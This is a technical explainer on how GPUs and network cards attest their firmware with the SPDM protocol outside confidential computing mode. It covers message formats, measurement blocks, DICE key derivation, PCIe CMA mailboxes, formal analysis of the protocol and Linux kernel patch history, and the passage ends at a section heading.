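# Attesting the firmware of GPUs and network cards with SPDM when confidential computing is off

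## What does it mean for a GPU or network card to attest its firmware?

Device attestation is a procedure in which a piece of hardware, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or a network card (NIC), gives another party a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it has loaded. Firmware is the software that runs on the device's own small processors, outside the server's operating system. For GPUs and network cards, the usual protocol for requesting the statement is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), published by the DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. NVIDIA presents attestation mainly as a prerequisite for confidential computing (CC), an operating mode in which hardware shields a workload's code and data from whoever runs the server. Attestation does not depend on CC, though, because a signed statement about firmware requires a key and some protected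 code inside the device, not encrypted memory or a shielded workload.

### A computer inside the computer

A GPU accepts work from the host (the server's main processor and operating system), but it also contains several microcontrollers that never run a customer's program. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieces together the security design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU from driver code, patents and intercepted messages, and describes three of these microcontrollers. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which then handles initialisation and resource management. The third, SEC2, appears to hold the chip's identity key, but this is partly inference because NVIDIA publishes little about the internals.

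These processors get some of their firmware from flash memory on the board and the rest from the server's disk. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, for example, lists files that ship with the driver, and the driver passes them to the GPU at start-up.

Network cards are built in much the same way. *What if you can't trust your network card?*, by Duflot, Perez and Morin, describes a typical card as having a management processor, working memory, a circuit that handles signals on the network cable, and a direct memory access (DMA) controller. The DMA controller lets the card read and write the host's memory without involving the main processor. Some cards also offer remote-management functions that keep working when the operating system is broken or the machine is off.

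The firmware matters so much because of DMA. The same three researchers, from the French security agency ANSSI, had earlier found a flaw in the login code of certain Broadcom cards. They ran their own code on the card by sending it ordinary network packets, then used DMA to plant a backdoor in the running operating system. The backdoor opened a command shell whenever a particular kind of packet arrived. The Register (2010) reported a related demonstration by the researcher Delugré, whose rootkit resided entirely in the card and left no trace on the operating system.

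A modern server can restrict DMA with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of host memory a device may access. This reduces the harm a device can do but doesn't eliminate it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over a GPU's memory from an ordinary user program, then gained full control of the host with the IOMMU on. They did this by corrupting buffers that the GPU is allowed to write and that the driver trusts. *NICraft* (2025) showed that malicious network card firmware could observe the host's processor cache well enough to detect periods of typing with over 96% precision.

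### Why a version string is weak evidence

An administrator normally checks a GPU's firmware version with a command. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi`, for example, prints a line such as "GSP Firmware Version : 470.01" (taken from NVIDIA's documentation for an old driver). A program on the host prints that line, so an altered driver can make it show any number. Altered firmware can also return the number of the release it replaced.

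Counterfeiters have relied on this. In October 2018 the developers of GPU-Z, a utility that displays details of graphics cards, added a detector for fakes. Gizmodo Australia explained that the fake cards carried a modified BIOS that identified them as more powerful and expensive models. Tom's Hardware's *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards* quoted the developers' example of a supposed RTX 2060 with a much older chip inside.

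A cleverer approach is to have the device compute a checksum over its entire memory, starting from a random number so that it can't compute the answer in advance. Duflot and colleagues describe problems with this. Malicious firmware can keep a compressed copy of the original, redirect the memory reads to that copy, and return the right checksum. Only the extra time reveals the substitution, so the checker must know the exact hardware and the fastest possible computation. An implementation for an Apple keyboard took up to two seconds, during which the keyboard did not respond. The method also assumes that the device can't get help from another machine while it computes, which is hard to justify for a network card.

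### A card that signs the hash of its firmware

The checksum scheme lacks something in the device that replacement firmware can't imitate. Suppose the maker of a simple network card adds a short program in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, and a private key that only this program can use.

When the card powers on, the read-only program reads the firmware $F$ from flash and computes its hash, $m = H(F)$. A hash is a fixed-length number calculated from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and there is no practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The program stores $m$, called a measurement, where the firmware can't overwrite it, and only then starts the firmware.

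Some time later a verifier, the party that does the checking, sends the card a nonce $N$, which is a fresh random number. The card returns $m$ together with a digital signature

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m \,\|\, N),$$

where $sk$ is the private key and $\|$ means that the card joins the two values before signing. Anyone with the matching public key can check $\sigma$, but only the holder of $sk$ can produce it. The nonce rules out replay, because an answer recorded last week contains last week's nonce. (SPDM's real messages carry a good deal more.)

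The verifier must still check that the public key belongs to a genuine card. The maker supplies a certificate, a signed statement that ties the key to a device. Another certificate authenticates the key that signed the first one, and so on up to a root certificate that the verifier already holds. On the H100, this chain has five certificates, according to Gu and colleagues. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver, and the verifier replaces the root with its own copy because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The verifier also checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked.

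Finally, the verifier compares $m$ with a reference value, which the maker publishes to show what measurement a given firmware release should produce. A real GPU reports more than one hash. The H100's report has 64 records covering firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA's verifier checks them against signed files of allowed values. If any record doesn't match, the verifier determines that the GPU is not in the expected state.

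The maker therefore both vouches for the key and defines good firmware. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues assign these jobs to two roles, an "endorser" and a "reference value provider". NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that NVIDIA does both for its networking products. A verifier that doesn't trust NVIDIA learns very little from an NVIDIA card's signature.

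The verifier must always accept something without proof, which engineers call the root of trust. In the imaginary card, it is the read-only program and the private key. A root of trust can be internal, on the chip itself, or external, in a separate chip that protects the device. Some H100 boards have both, so an external controller and the FSP's own boot code each check the FSP's firmware.

If the firmware could use the private signing key, altered firmware could sign the old hash. The H100 addresses this by deriving the key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of the early firmware. If that firmware changes, the key changes too, and the old certificate no longer matches it. DICE is the general name for such schemes.

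The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have produced the measurements at boot and signed them much later. If a card measured its firmware at boot three months ago, today's signature covers a three-month-old hash. Such a check would not have detected the Broadcom attack, because the card loaded genuine firmware and the attacker subverted it later, while it was running.

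### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot is a different mechanism from attestation, though people often confuse the two. With secure boot, the device checks the maker's signature on firmware before running it, and refuses to run it if the check fails. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes the sequence on recent NVIDIA GPUs. The driver sends the FSP the memory address of a firmware image along with its signatures, the FSP authenticates the image and boots it, and that image loads the GSP's main firmware. Other Linux kernel documentation describes a design in which a program stored in the GPU's BIOS chip checks the firmware after each reset.

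All of this happens inside the device, and nobody outside receives proof of the outcome. With measured boot, the device hashes what it loads and stores the result, whether or not it would have refused to load anything. With attestation, the device signs that record and sends it to someone outside.

If a maker ships release 1.0 with a security hole and fixes it in 1.1, both releases carry valid signatures, so secure boot accepts either one unless the maker has revoked 1.0. A verifier can tell from the measurement which release the card loaded. But measurement alone doesn't stop firmware from running, so a card with measured boot and no secure boot would run malicious firmware and report its hash accurately.

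According to NVIDIA, its Turing and Ampere GPUs introduced encrypted firmware and the revocation of old firmware releases, while measured and attested boot arrived with Hopper, the generation of the H100.

### What confidential computing mode adds

CC mode runs the workload in a shielded environment and uses attestation to control entry to it. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts with keys that the host's operator never holds. The GPU encrypts its transfers to and from that machine, and a firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that with the mode off, host administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. The loss of speed from CC mode is moderate. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss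 of about 1–3% for well-configured inference, 30–40% with unmodified serving software, and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. For large training clusters, the lost features probably matter more. The *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data directly into and out of GPU memory, as unsupported. Without it, traffic between servers has to pass through the main processor at both ends. The guide also rules out two ways of sharing one GPU among several jobs, and the mode's firewalls block profiling tools. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 add that the mode works only with main processors that support confidential virtual machines. An operator who owns both the servers and the workload has little reason to accept the slowdown and these restrictions, and many clusters run with CC off.

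### Who doubts whom

How much a signed measurement is worth depends on who is checking and whom they distrust. Two situations need separating.

In the first case, an administrator trusts the host but doubts the device. Someone may have tampered with the card before delivery, or a previous customer may have rewritten its flash. Duflot and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, since the operating system acts as the verifier and therefore has to be sound. NVIDIA's definition of attestation for its networking products also has a host or platform check the state of a device. The administrator assumes that the host passes on the nonce and the reply unaltered, and that only the device could falsify the reply.

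In the second situation, a remote party, such as a cloud customer or an inspector who wants to know what a data centre is doing, doubts the people who control the host. Birkholz and colleagues include a case of this kind, in which a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model inside a device and wants to keep the model from attackers, who may include the device's buyer. The adversary is much stronger than in the first situation. Gu and colleagues assume that such an adversary controls the boot firmware, the operating system and the management controller (a small separate computer that manages the server), and can reflash, detach and reconnect GPUs.

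Every message between the remote verifier and the device then passes through the adversary. The signature prevents the adversary from editing the reply, but not from forwarding the nonce to another genuine card, in a different rack or building, and returning that card's valid answer. With CC off, the adversary can also alter the GPU's memory after the GPU has signed. So a reply that satisfies a careful administrator can still give an outside inspector very little assurance.

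### Which device, what firmware, what computation

There are three things a verifier might want to know: which device is this, what firmware did it load, and what did it compute?

The certificate chain shows that the reply came from a genuine device of a certain model with a certain key, but not which physical device holds that key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The company needs its own list of keys to do this. Similarly, a verifier checking a particular GPU in a particular server needs a reason to believe that the key is in that GPU.

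Measurements and reference values address the second question, for the moment at which the device took the measurements.

The third concerns the customer's programs, which the GPU loads after its firmware has started and which the firmware's hash does not cover. With the same firmware and settings, a GPU can report identical measurements whether it is training a language model or running a weather simulation.

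## How does SPDM produce a signed measurement?

SPDM breaks the exchange between a verifier and a card into a fixed set of messages. The party that asks is the requester, normally the host or its management controller, and the device that answers is the responder. A requester that has never dealt with a device before sends up to seven kinds of request to get a signed list of measurements. Every message begins with four bytes: the SPDM version, a code for the type of message, and two parameters. An answer has the code of its request with the top bit cleared, so `GET_MEASUREMENTS` is 0xE0 and its answer, `MEASUREMENTS`, is 0x60. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which two digits make one byte.)

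### The seven requests

The codes in this table come from NVIDIA's list of commands for its network devices. The rules on skipping requests come from DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), which defines version 1.4.

| Request | Code | What the device sends back | When the requester can skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET_VERSION` | 0x84 | The SPDM versions it supports | If the device remembers an earlier negotiation |
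| `GET_CAPABILITIES` | 0xE1 | The optional features it supports | Same |
| `NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS` | 0xE3 | The hash and signature algorithms it has selected | Same |
| `GET_DIGESTS` | 0x81 | A hash of each certificate chain it stores | If the requester already has the chain or asks for it directly |
| `GET_CERTIFICATE` | 0x82 | A certificate chain | If the requester already has the chain or the public key |
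| `CHALLENGE` | 0x83 | A signature over the conversation so far | Always, though DMTF recommends sending it once |
| `GET_MEASUREMENTS` | 0xE0 | Measurements, with a signature on request | Never, if the requester wants the individual measurements |

The first three requests always go in the same order: version, capabilities and algorithms. DMTF calls these requests and their answers VCA. None of these messages is signed, so when the answers arrive, the requester can't tell whether an attacker on the connection wrote them.

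A device's capabilities include a two-bit field called `MEAS_CAP`, which shows whether the device offers no measurements (00), unsigned measurements only (01) or signed ones (10). NVIDIA gives the value 2 (binary 10) for its network devices. A separate flag, `MEAS_FRESH_CAP`, shows whether the device can take new measurements while it runs. If the flag is 0, a requester that needs fresh measurements must first reset the device. NVIDIA's list of capabilities for these devices doesn't include the flag, so a new signature from one of them may well cover an old measurement.

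In the algorithm step, the requester lists the algorithms it supports, and the device selects one hash algorithm for the protocol's own records and one for the measurements. The two can differ. NVIDIA's network devices support one hash, SHA-384, and one kind of signature, made with a P-384 elliptic-curve key.

A device can store up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots. Slot 0 is for the chain that the maker installs in a trusted setting, such as the factory. A requester that kept the chain from last time can use `GET_DIGESTS` to compare a short hash instead of downloading the certificates again with `GET_CERTIFICATE`. Neither request proves that the device is genuine, because certificates are public and a counterfeit card could send a copy of a genuine card's.

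In a `CHALLENGE` request, the requester sends a 32-byte nonce, and the device signs a record of the conversation that includes it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key took part in this conversation. It also shows that nobody altered the messages in transit, because a changed message would leave the two sides with different records and the signature check would fail.

The requester can also ask for a summary of the measurements when it sends `CHALLENGE`. The device joins its measurements in order, hashes the result and signs that hash with the rest of its answer. The summary can cover every measurement, or only those of the components that the answer itself depends on. A requester that already has the expected value of each measurement could check only the summary, but if it didn't match, the requester couldn't tell which measurement had changed.

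`GET_MEASUREMENTS` retrieves the measurements. If the second parameter is 0, the device returns only the number of measurements it has. A value from 0x01 to 0xFE selects one of them, and 0xFF selects all. The requester asks for a signature by setting the lowest bit of the first parameter, and must then also send a nonce and the number of the slot whose key the device should use.

A small processor can take some time to sign. If the device isn't ready, it sends an error message with a waiting time and a token. The requester later collects the answer with an eighth request, `RESPOND_IF_READY` (0xFF). The device gives the waiting time as an exponent of 2, so 8 means $2^8 = 256$ microseconds.

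The whole sequence is fairly quick. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) measured the overhead of each message on a simple virtual device and put the start-up time at tens of milliseconds. The microcontroller on a real card may be slower than the computer that simulated the device. In the same study, encrypting the data slowed sequential reads and writes on a virtual hard drive by several orders of magnitude, but a requester that only collects measurements doesn't need encryption.

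### Inside a measurement block

A device packs each measurement into a block, which starts with seven bytes of description:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 1 | The block's number on this device |
| Measurement specification | 1 | The format of the rest, normally DMTF's own |
| Measurement size | 2 | The length of everything that follows |
| Value type | 1 | What the device measured, and whether the value is a hash or raw |
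| Value size | 2 | The length of the value |
| Value | varies | The hash or the raw data |

Suppose the first block on a card holds the SHA-384 hash of its firmware. The hash is 48 bytes (0x30) long, and the fields for its type and size add three bytes, for a total of 51 (0x33). The block therefore begins with `01 01 33 00 01 30 00`, followed by the hash. Each two-byte number is stored with its low byte first. The whole block takes 55 bytes. If all 64 records in an H100's report had this form, they would take 3,520 bytes.

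The value type has two parts. Its lower seven bits identify what the device measured:

| Type | What the value describes |
|---|---|
| 0x0 | Code in read-only memory |
| 0x1 | Firmware that can change |
| 0x2 | Hardware configuration, such as straps (connections on the board that set options at power-on) |
| 0x3 | Firmware configuration |
| 0x4 | A manifest, which describes the other blocks, in the maker's own format |
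| 0x5 | Operating mode and debug state |
| 0x6 | Firmware version number |
| 0x7 | Firmware security version number |
| 0x8 | A running hash of several items |
| 0xA | A manifest with a standard header |

The top bit of the type byte is 0 for a hash and 1 for raw data, so a hash of the firmware has type 0x01 and a raw version number has type 0x86.

A verifier can only check whether a hash equals a value it already has, whereas it can apply rules to raw data. If the maker ships a new release and the verifier hasn't received the new reference hash, the check fails, and the verifier can't tell from the hash whether the firmware is newer or malicious. With raw data, the maker can, for example, raise the security version number when it fixes a serious vulnerability, and a verifier can then accept any firmware numbered 5 or above without a hash for every release.

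Raw data can expose secrets, so DMTF advises manufacturers to keep them out of that data and lets a device send a hash when it can't reveal the original. A raw version number is also weaker evidence than a hash, because it is only as reliable as the code on the device that reports it. It is much like the version string from `nvidia-smi` with a signature that stops the host from altering it.

Measurement type 0x5 has separate bits for whether a debugging mode is active now, has been active since the last reset, or has ever been active since the device left manufacturing. The last two cover "invasive" debugging, which I expect includes changing memory, and such a change could leave all the firmware hashes intact. The device also sends a list of the states it can report, and a zero for "debugging active" is meaningful only if that state is on the list.

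The record since the last reset covers both invasive and non-invasive debugging, while the lifetime record covers only invasive debugging.

DMTF standardises the layout of a measurement block, but the manufacturer decides what to measure at indices 0x01 to 0xEF. Block 5 can be boot code on one card and a configuration table on another. Only two indices have a fixed meaning, 0xFD for the manifest and 0xFE for the operating mode. A verifier therefore needs the manufacturer's documentation or a manifest to interpret the blocks.

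The running hash of type 0x8 lets one block cover a series of items. The device starts with $h_0$, a string of zeros, and for each item $d_i$ computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i).$$

The final value depends on every item and on their order. TPMs, the security chips on many servers, use the same method to record what the host booted. A verifier can't recover the items from the final hash, so it needs a log of them. It repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches.

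### What the signature covers

The imaginary card in the previous section signed its measurement joined to a nonce. An SPDM device signs whole messages. Let $q_i$ be the $i$-th `GET_MEASUREMENTS` request and $r_i$ the answer to it, without the signature. Under version 1.1 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, the device computes

$$\sigma_{1.1} = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(q_1 \,\|\, r_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, q_n \,\|\, r_n)\big).$$

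The signature covers both the requester's nonce, which is in the last request, and the measurements in the answers. Usually there is only one request ($n = 1$). A requester can also read the blocks one at a time without signatures and request a single signature at the end, which saves the device some work. If the requester sends any other kind of message in between, the record is reset and the final signature doesn't cover the earlier answers. DMTF therefore advises requesters not to use any measurement until they have checked the signature.

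Version 1.2 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* puts the six negotiation messages at the front and adds a label for the purpose of the signature:

$$\sigma_{1.2+} = \mathrm{SPDMsign}_{sk}\big(\mathrm{VCA} \,\|\, q_1 \,\|\, r_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, q_n \,\|\, r_n,\ \text{"measurements signing"}\big).$$

Versions 1.3 and 1.4 keep this form. `CHALLENGE` uses a different label, so nobody can pass off a signature from one request as the answer to the other.

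In SPDM 1.2, the signature on the measurements also covers the negotiation messages, so the requester can detect tampering with them. Suppose an attacker removes the stronger algorithms from the requester's list so that the device selects a weak one. The requester's record of the negotiation then differs from the device's, and signature verification fails. In version 1.1, the signature doesn't cover the negotiation, so verification can still succeed.

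A version 1.1 requester can close most of this gap with `CHALLENGE`, whose signature covers the negotiation unless the two sides skipped it and reused an earlier result. In version 1.4, the signature covers the negotiation in both cases. The gap is also narrow on a device with few options. NVIDIA's network devices offer a single hash and a single type of signature, so an attacker has little to downgrade.

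A verifier that wasn't present for the exchange can check a version 1.1 signature with only the measurement requests, the responses and the device's certificates. For version 1.2 and later, it also needs the negotiation messages, so someone must save and send those too.

### Decoding NVIDIA's sample evidence

NVIDIA's published sample for Blackwell GPUs uses the older format. The sample is output from the command `nvattest collect-evidence`, shown in the *Getting Started* guide to Corelib, a library for collecting evidence from a GPU. The guide shows only the first four characters of the evidence field, `EeAB`.

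The field is in base64, which writes binary data as text. Each character represents six bits, so four characters represent three bytes. In the base64 alphabet, E is 4, e is 30, A is 0 and B is 1:

| | E | e | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Six bits | 000100 | 011110 | 000000 | 000001 |

Joined together and divided into groups of eight, the bits are 00010001, 11100000 and 00000001. In hexadecimal, that's `11 E0 01`.

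These are the first three bytes of an SPDM message. The first, 0x11, stands for version 1.1. The second, 0xE0, is the code for `GET_MEASUREMENTS`. The third is the first parameter, and its lowest bit is 1, which requests a signature. The evidence therefore begins with the request, which makes sense because the version 1.1 signature covers both the request and the GPU's response.

In an SPDM 1.1 measurement request, the fourth byte selects the measurement blocks, the next 32 bytes hold the nonce, and the last byte gives the certificate slot. The request is 37 bytes long, and the response should start immediately after it with `11 60`.

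The sample output also has a separate field for the 32-byte nonce (64 hexadecimal digits). A verifier shouldn't rely on this copy, because it is outside the signed data and anyone who handles the file can change it. The verifier should compare the nonce it issued with the one inside the evidence. The field that gives the GPU's architecture as Blackwell is also outside the signed data, so a verifier shouldn't rely on it either. The certificate field begins `LS0tLS1CRUdJTi`, which decodes to `-----BEGIN`, the usual start of a certificate stored as text.

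### How DICE ties the key to the firmware

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) stops replacement firmware from signing the old hash, because the device's key depends on the firmware it loads.

Take a card whose firmware loads in two layers, a small first layer $F_1$ and the main firmware $F_2$. The chip contains a secret $U$ that is different on every card. At power-on, the read-only code hashes the first layer and computes

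$$c_1 = \mathrm{KDF}(U, H(F_1)),$$

where KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that turns its inputs into a new secret. The read-only code then blocks access to $U$ until the next reset and starts $F_1$ with $c_1$. The first layer does the same for the second. It computes $c_2 = \mathrm{KDF}(c_1, H(F_2))$, erases $c_1$ and starts $F_2$ with $c_2$.

Each layer also derives a key pair from its secret. The maker certifies the first layer's public key at the factory. While the first layer still has its private key, it signs a certificate that contains the second layer's public key and $H(F_2)$. The second layer then signs SPDM messages with its own key. DMTF calls this kind of arrangement, in which the device issues the last certificate itself, the alias certificate model.

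If an attacker replaces $F_2$ with $F_2'$, the hash changes, so the card derives a different secret and key. The new firmware can't calculate the old key because $c_1$ is no longer available. It can sign messages with its new key, but the first layer's certificate for that key contains $H(F_2')$, so the verifier can see that the firmware isn't the expected one.

If the attacker replaces $F_1$ instead, the first key also changes, and the maker has never certified the new one. The same happens when the maker legitimately updates $F_1$, which is a good reason to keep that layer small and change it rarely.

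All of this happens at start-up, so an attacker who takes over $F_2$ while it is running gets a key that matches the original firmware and can sign anything with it. A maker can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a separate processor, as NVIDIA appears to do with SEC2 on the H100.

### Versions from 2019 to 2026

DMTF published SPDM 1.0 in October 2019 and version 1.1 in July 2020. Version 1.1 has five types of measurement value: read-only code, changeable firmware, hardware configuration, firmware configuration and the manifest. Debug modes fall under hardware configuration and have no standard layout. The specification also lets a requester ask for measurements in an encrypted session.

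Version 1.2 (November 2021) made the largest changes to the evidence. It added the longer signature, the structured report on debugging and the two kinds of version number, and it lets the requester ask for raw data instead of a hash. A device can also report, in a signed response, that a block has changed since the requester read it earlier in the same series. DMTF still maintains this version and issued a corrected edition, 1.2.4, in October 2025.

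Version 1.3 (April 2023) added the running hash, a request for the log that goes with it, and the manifest with a standard header. It also added notifications, so a device can alert a requester when a measurement changes instead of waiting for the next request.

Version 1.3 also lets the requester check an update before it takes effect, by setting a bit in the request to get the measurements that will apply afterwards. A verifier that looks only at the measurement blocks could mistake the hash of the pending firmware for the hash of the running firmware. The signature covers the request, so the verifier can use the bit to tell them apart.

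SPDM 1.4 (May 2025) left the measurement blocks largely unchanged and added two signature algorithms, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, designed to withstand quantum computers. A device can't combine either one with a conventional signature in a hybrid scheme. The new signatures are kilobytes long, compared with 96 bytes for a P-384 signature.

In February 2026, ISO and IEC published the first edition of ISO/IEC 25706, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*. It brings together DMTF's existing SPDM specifications, including the main one, as an international standard, and is not a successor to version 1.4.

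### What researchers have proved about the protocol

In its first few years, SPDM had broad industry support but very little public security analysis. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) found only a three-page discussion of threats in a DMTF white paper. It presents the first formal models of the protocol, based on version 1.2.1.

They used Tamarin, a program that takes a description of a protocol, an attacker and a security property, and searches for a proof that the property holds or an attack that breaks it. The attacker controls the network and can read, drop, change and insert messages. Tamarin treats hashes and signatures as perfect, so the attacker can't forge a signature without the key. Working out the protocol's rules from almost 200 pages of text and building the models took six to seven person-months.

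SPDM was too complex for Tamarin to handle in one piece, so researchers divided it into four models, one for attestation and three for the different ways of setting up an encrypted session. The attestation model covers negotiation, certificates, `CHALLENGE` and signed measurements. The researchers left out unsigned measurements, which can't authenticate anything.

The main result for attestation is that if a requester accepts a signed measurement under an honest device's public key, the holder of that key sent that measurement and it arrived unaltered. Tamarin proved this in six seconds, using four intermediate results.

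DMTF recommends an earlier `CHALLENGE`, but the proof didn't depend on one, and Cremers and colleagues found no need for it against the attackers they considered. They also noted that a successful `CHALLENGE` doesn't protect unsigned measurements that follow it. Their finding applies to version 1.2, where the signature on the measurements covers the negotiation. It doesn't automatically extend to version 1.1, which NVIDIA's sample uses and where `CHALLENGE` still has some use.

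The researchers acknowledged that their separate models couldn't reveal an attack that mixes messages from different ways of setting up a session. They later combined the models into one and found such an attack, which broke authentication for sessions based on a pre-shared key, a secret that both sides hold before they make contact. The developers fixed the reference software and the standard. DMTF's list of changes for version 1.3 includes a separate starting value for deriving the keys of these sessions, which is probably part of the fix.

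The attack was on session setup, so it didn't undermine the signature on a measurement. NVIDIA's list of commands for its network devices doesn't include the requests that start a session.

A proof about messages also assumes that an honest device measures its firmware correctly and keeps its key secret. A flaw in the read-only code would break that assumption without breaking the protocol. Cremers and colleagues also noted that SPDM authenticates keys rather than devices, which is a problem for attestation. They recommended including a hardware identifier in the signed record, since version 1.2.1 had no way to check that an identifier and a key belong together.

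## How does the request reach the device?

SPDM defines the messages, and other standards define how to transport them. A measurement request can reach a card in three ways. The host's operating system can write it to a mailbox on the card over PCIe, the high-speed bus that connects cards to the main processor. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can send it over a management bus. Or a program can call the card maker's own library, which passes the request to the maker's driver.

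The signature protects the answer from tampering on every route, but whoever controls the route can choose which device gets the request and can withhold the answer.

### A mailbox in configuration space

Every PCIe device has a configuration space, a set of registers that the host reads at start-up to find out what the device is. PCI-SIG, the industry body behind PCIe, added an optional mailbox to the configuration space called Data Object Exchange (DOE). Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA) is the part of the PCIe specification that covers running SPDM through this mailbox.

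The host writes to the mailbox one 32-bit word at a time. It checks that the mailbox isn't busy, then writes two header words with the message's type (1 for SPDM) and length. Next it writes the SPDM message and sets a "go" bit. When a status bit shows that the answer is ready, the host reads it from a second register, again one word at a time.

The host needs 12 writes to send the 37-byte measurement request of SPDM 1.1, including the header and the padding to a whole number of words. If a device returns 64 measurement blocks of 55 bytes and a 96-byte signature, the host needs 917 reads. That is far below the mailbox's limit of $2^{18}$ words, or one mebibyte.

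Linux lets only root write to configuration space, so an ordinary user can't use the mailbox directly. The device also has to be awake. The specification makes SPDM optional in low-power states and gives the host no way to find out whether a device supports it there, so *Authenticate devices on enumeration* (Cameron, 2026) wakes the device before every exchange.

CMA is optional too. It requires a protected key, a certificate from the factory and code that can hash and sign, which would be a lot to add to a cheap USB controller. The Linux driver in *Add a PCI TSM CMA driver using SPDM* (Francis, 2026) looks for a mailbox that accepts SPDM messages and skips any device without one.

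Two features used in CC build on CMA. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link with keys sent over an SPDM session, and TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine take control of a device. A device can have CMA without either. In a message that Gunthorpe (2026) quotes, the kernel developer Lukas Wunner pointed out that products with CMA but not TDISP already exist. A host can use CMA on these devices for attestation alone.

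### The name in the certificate

Cremers and colleagues wanted a hardware identifier in SPDM's signed record. Version 6.1 of the PCIe specification puts one in the device's certificate instead.

The device's own certificate, the last in its chain, must contain a Subject Alternative Name. Website certificates use the same field to list domain names. For an invented network card, the name would look like this:

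```
Vendor=1234:Device=5678:CC=020000:REV=01:SSVID=1234:SSID=0001:0011223344556677
```

The fields are the maker, the model, the class of device (here an Ethernet controller), the revision, the maker and model of the complete board, and a serial number. All of these are also in configuration space. The kernel patch *Validate Subject Alternative Name in certificates*, by Wunner (2026), builds the expected name from configuration space and compares it with the certificate byte for byte.

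Configuration space is unsigned, so a malicious card can report the identity of any model and get the host to load that model's driver. With the check in place, the reported identity must match a signed certificate, and the card must hold that certificate's private key. The name doesn't include the card's position in the server. If a card reports no serial number, Wunner's code leaves that field out, and the name fits every card of the same model and revision.

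PCIe 6.2 dropped the 6.1 format but still requires the certificate to contain the information that software normally uses to choose a driver. The specification's editor and the engineer who wrote the change explained the reason to Wunner. Some cards contain FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, and their identity can change after a firmware update, so the old certificate no longer matches. The working group couldn't agree on a better rule, so it removed the text. The editor and engineer advised Wunner to treat the 6.1 format as the de facto standard because existing products follow it. Wunner considers the FPGA problem easy to solve, since the host can authenticate the card again after an update.

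The root end of the certificate chain has a bigger gap. PCIe 6.1 strongly recommends checking that the maker named in a device's certificate is the one that signed it, but doesn't define how a root certificate should identify its maker. Linux therefore can't make this check, and one maker could sign certificates for another maker's devices.

The 6.1 text also allows a signed file of reference values, or a pointer to one, instead of the name. Wunner ignores this option because such a file serves a different purpose and the specification doesn't explain how to put one in a certificate.

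### Linux patches from 2021 to 2026

Jonathan Cameron of Huawei proposed CMA support for Linux in August 2021. In his design, an administrator loads trusted root certificates into a kernel keyring, a protected store for keys, and the kernel checks each device's certificates against those roots (Cameron, 2021).

Wunner reworked the code and posted a first version in 2023. The kernel would authenticate every capable device when it found the device at start-up, and again after a reset or on waking from sleep. The second version, *PCI device authentication* by Wunner (2024), added most of what a remote verifier needs. It used sysfs, a directory of virtual files through which Linux presents its devices. A program could set the next nonce in one file and start a new exchange by writing `re` to another, called `authenticated`. It could then read the certificates and a log of the device's signatures.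 James Bottomley, another kernel developer, had asked for the log at a conference so that remote attestation services could recheck the signatures.

None of this was in the kernel when Alistair Francis of Western Digital began to rewrite the SPDM code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Such errors are a risk because the kernel has to interpret messages from a device it doesn't yet trust, and the SPDM specification had grown to almost 250 pages by version 1.3. The February 2025 rewrite let programs see only whether a device had authenticated. Francis (2025) left everything else out of *Rust implementation of SPDM* "to avoid the debate about how to do that".

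A third draft in February 2026 passed evidence and certificates to programs through netlink, a message channel between the kernel and ordinary software. The draft also accepted a nonce from the caller.

In May 2026, Francis moved CMA into the PCI TSM framework. A TSM (TEE Security Manager) is normally part of the processor maker's firmware and sets up devices for confidential virtual machines. Under the new design, the kernel's SPDM library becomes another TSM driver, so programs can use the same commands with or without CC. To authenticate a device, an administrator writes the driver's name, such as `tsm0`, to the `connect` file in the device's sysfs directory, then reads the result from `authenticated`. Francis tested this on an emulated solid-state drive.

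The May series does less than the February draft because Francis wanted the smallest version that kernel maintainers might accept. According to Francis (2026), it doesn't give programs any evidence or certificates, or accept a nonce from them. The patches implement the SPDM requests up to `CHALLENGE` but not `GET_MEASUREMENTS`, so an administrator could find out that a card holds a key, but not which firmware it loaded.

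The framework also needed changes, because the merged code worked only with devices that had IDE or TDISP. Francis wrote in May that his workaround seemed "hackier" the more he thought about it, and in June he asked again for a better idea. The second version, posted on 23 June, had 21 patches, and one of them still let the framework connect to devices with neither feature.

### Should the kernel judge the evidence?

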